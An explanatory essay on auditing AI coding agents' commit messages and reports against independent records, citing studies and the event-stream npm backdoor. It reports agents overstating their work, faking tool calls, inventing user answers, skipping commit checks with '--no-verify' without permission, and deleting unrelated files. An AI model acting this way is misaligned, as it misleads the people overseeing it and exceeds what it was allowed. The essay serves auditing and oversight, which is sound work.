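Stetsenko's proposal, Lore, would have agents add labeled lines to their commit messages, in Git's trailer format, for information that the diff does not contain. These lines cover constraints on the change, rejected alternatives, the author's confidence, and what the author did and did not test. In Stetsenko's example, a `Tested` line lists one case of an expired login token, and a `Not-tested` line lists a slow start of the login service.

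These two lines would help an auditor most, because each contains a specific claim to compare with a test log. An auditor can't tell from "All tests pass" which behaviour the tests cover. A `Not-tested` line also gives the agent an obvious place to admit a gap, but every line is optional, so an agent can leave it out.

The other lines mostly add claims that reviewers cannot check against the diff. An agent could invent a rejected alternative as easily as a reason, and the message would still match its diff. Stetsenko concedes that Lore does not solve the problem of trust and argues only that it makes trust easier to audit.

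Nobody appears to have tested the Lore format. Stetsenko suggests a six-month trial with two teams on the same project, one using Lore and the other Conventional Commits. It would measure how often agents succeed, how long a correct solution takes, how often agents propose an approach the team has already rejected, and how many rounds of review each change needs. For an audit, the trial should also measure how many of the lines Lore adds to commit messages are true.

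### An accurate message on a harmful change

Zhang and colleagues cite the event-stream backdoor as an example of a misleading commit message, but an accurate message would not have made the change safe. In September 2018, a user called right9ctrl, who had taken over the project, released a version that depended on a new package, flatmap-stream. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, reports in *The event-stream vulnerability* that the attack's author created the package to carry it out.

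If a commit adds flatmap-stream and its message says so, the message matches the diff even though the package contained harmful code. The message could even have described the package's purpose accurately. *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times*, an early report by the security company Snyk, notes that the package appeared to perform its promised function. The package's author had disguised the harmful code to make it hard to recognize.

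Reading the package's public source would not have been enough either. CNCF describes the files on GitHub as innocent-looking, but the copy on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, contained extra code that attacked users of the Copay cryptocurrency wallet. At the time, npm did not require a published package to match its public source.

The dependency went unnoticed for about two and a half months, until a user reported that it looked strange. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports 8 million downloads. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* says that the registry's security team learned of the attack on November 26 and removed flatmap-stream and the affected version of event-stream.

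Neither the commit message nor the diff contained the extra code, so comparing them could not have exposed it. A comparison of the published package with its public source could have, and is worth making for any new dependency an agent adds, regardless of the commit message.

### Which record settles which claim

For claims that a diff cannot settle, the auditor needs a record that the agent did not write.

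| Claim or question | Record to check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent stay within the task? | The request it received | Whether an unrequested change was necessary |
| "All tests pass" | The full test log for the same files | Whether the tests would catch the fault |
| "I checked every caller" | The session transcript | Whether the agent understood what it read |
| "Support staff asked for this" | The issue or conversation | Whether the change solves their problem |
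| "The fix is live" | The deployment log | Whether the fix works for users |

Comparing the diff with the request does not involve the message, so it works even when the agent wrote the message from the diff. The auditor asks whether each significant change was requested or needed for the requested work, and can also look for requested work that is missing from the diff.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that go beyond harmless requests by deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials, or rewriting configuration the user never mentioned. The paper treats this as a problem of authorization, not ability. A diff shows such changes only in files that Git tracks, so an auditor needs the session transcript, which records the agent's commands and their output, to find the rest.

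A test log should be complete and identify the version it covers. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent filtered a checking tool's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean." That line showed only that the check had run, and a later run found a formatting error. In another session, the agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health result was for an older commit.

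Even a genuine log is limited evidence if the agent wrote the tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from 140 open-source projects. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but 51% when each request built on the last.

Gupta attributes the drop to mistakes that the agents' own tests missed. The agent declared the request done, and the next request failed about twice as often. Asking the agents to review code helped little, since they could tell whether an implementation was correct only 53% of the time. An independent test of the original complaint is therefore much better evidence for the claim "fixes the crash" than a log of the agent's own tests.

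The session transcript settles many claims about what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its only commands had searched the text of the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. Transcripts also show steps that leave no trace in the commit. For example, Transluce describes an agent that, without permission, used Git's `--no-verify` option, which skips a project's automatic checks before a commit.

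Software outside the agent's control should record the transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an analysis by the evaluation group METR of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

To check the stated reason for a change, the auditor should look for the issue or conversation in which a person gave it. A file in the repository is not enough if the agent wrote it. In one session that Transluce describes, an agent tried to ask the user 16 questions through a broken tool and got only empty replies. It invented the answers, recorded them in a file as the user's decisions and committed the file. A commit message such as "Record the user's decisions" would have matched the diff. The diff in the Apache Doris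 commit didn't contradict the false reason either.

Few projects have time to check all these records for every commit that passes. Reviewers can reasonably start with commits that touch dependencies, permissions, passwords or the build process, then draw a random sample from the rest. If a sample of 200 contains no serious problems, the true rate of such problems among the remaining commits could still be as high as 1.9%.

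### How often agents misreport their work

Four studies from 2026 compared agents' accounts of their work with records of what the agents did. Three used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to log their work, so their results are not independent of each other.

| Study | Material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | Sessions in which the agent oversold its work | 34.7% (1.8% severe) |
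| Transluce | 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions | Same | 5.7% (0.1% severe) |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 SWE-chat work reports | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 5,115 SWE-chat sessions | Share of actions the report mentions | 9.4% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | 774 incomplete file reviews | Reports that hid the gap | 80.4% |

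The Transluce study is the most directly relevant to commit messages, because its rules include them in the claims to check. Claude Opus 5 judged about 8,600 transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production.

A session counted if it contained even one misleading claim, including one the agent later corrected. The published rates do not separate commit messages from chat, so the share of sessions with a commit message that oversold the change could be far below 34.7%. The rates for the two collections also differ about sixfold, probably because the users, tasks and models differed. One older model, Opus 4.6, accounts for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the table. Transluce has published its data, so somebody could count the cases in commit messages.

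Yang and colleagues sampled sessions at random and took one report from each. One researcher compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. Of the 162 reports with a false or unsupported claim, 100 had more than one such claim.

To learn what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers also examined 339 claims from cases in which a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the problem. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them. A diff could expose some of these overstatements. One agent said it had added tooltips in seven places, including a chart button, but for that button it had added only the import.

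Many of the others concern effects that a reader cannot confirm from the diff. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still requested only 100 results. "Raise the default limit to 20,000" would have been an accurate commit message for the same edit. The 37.2% is therefore probably too high for messages that describe only the code, and more relevant to long messages that also include claims about what the change will achieve.

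Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure coverage in 5,115 of their 5,851 sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Many actions are routine steps, such as reading a file, that nobody expects a commit message to mention. The 9.4% figure therefore does not measure how often reports omit changes in the diff, but it does mean that a report cannot replace the transcript.

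They used a language model to match many of the claims to actions, and a check by hand showed that it accepted too many matches (kappa was 0.185), so the true share of actions mentioned may be even lower. Their figure of 35.3% for unsupported claims is unreliable for the same reason, and they draw no conclusion from it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested 12 models on file reviews rather than commits, giving each model up to five tasks with 20 runs per task. It counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In the 774 runs that left a file unopened, 52.8% of the reports claimed a complete review and 27.5% did not disclose the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour.

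The closest equivalent in a commit message is a claim such as "checked every caller". Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for those that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their admission warned the user that somebody still had to look at the remaining files.

### One commit, four records

The rewritten reminder commit is a useful test case because its message matches its diff. Suppose the auditor also has the request and a log from the project's automated test service, both invented for this example.

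```
Request (issue 212)
Reminders crash for users with no email address. Support
has had complaints all week. Skip those users and add a test.
```

Test log
Files: tree 7c1e9a4    Command: pytest
148 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped
```

The log identifies the files by their "tree", an identifier that Git calculates from the files alone. A commit's identifier changes whenever somebody edits its message, so the auditor could not use that identifier to link this log to the rewritten commit.

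| Item | Checked against | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message: skips users with no address | Diff | The function returns early for them | True |
| Message: removes `retry()` | Diff | The function's lines are gone | True |
| Message: nothing calls `retry()` | Search of all files | No other mention | True |
| Message: shortens the timeout | Diff | 30 seconds became 5 | True |
| Message: slow servers delayed the queue | Request | No mention | Cannot tell |
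| Message: all tests pass | Test log | 148 passed on these files | True |
| Request: skip those users | Diff | The new check does this | Done |
| Request: add a test | Diff | No test added | Not done |
| Diff: `retry()` removed | Request | Not requested | Accept with a note |
| Diff: timeout shortened | Request | Not requested | Needs approval |

A checker that saw only the message and diff should pass this commit. The auditor should still send it back, because the agent did not write the requested test and changed the timeout without approval. The clean test log does not make up for the missing test. The diff adds no tests, so all 148 existed before the change, and they may well have passed on the code that crashed.

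The auditor should store the agent's first message with this record. In that message, the agent claimed to have added a test that is not in the commit. The session transcript would show whether the agent wrote the test and then deleted it, or never wrote it.
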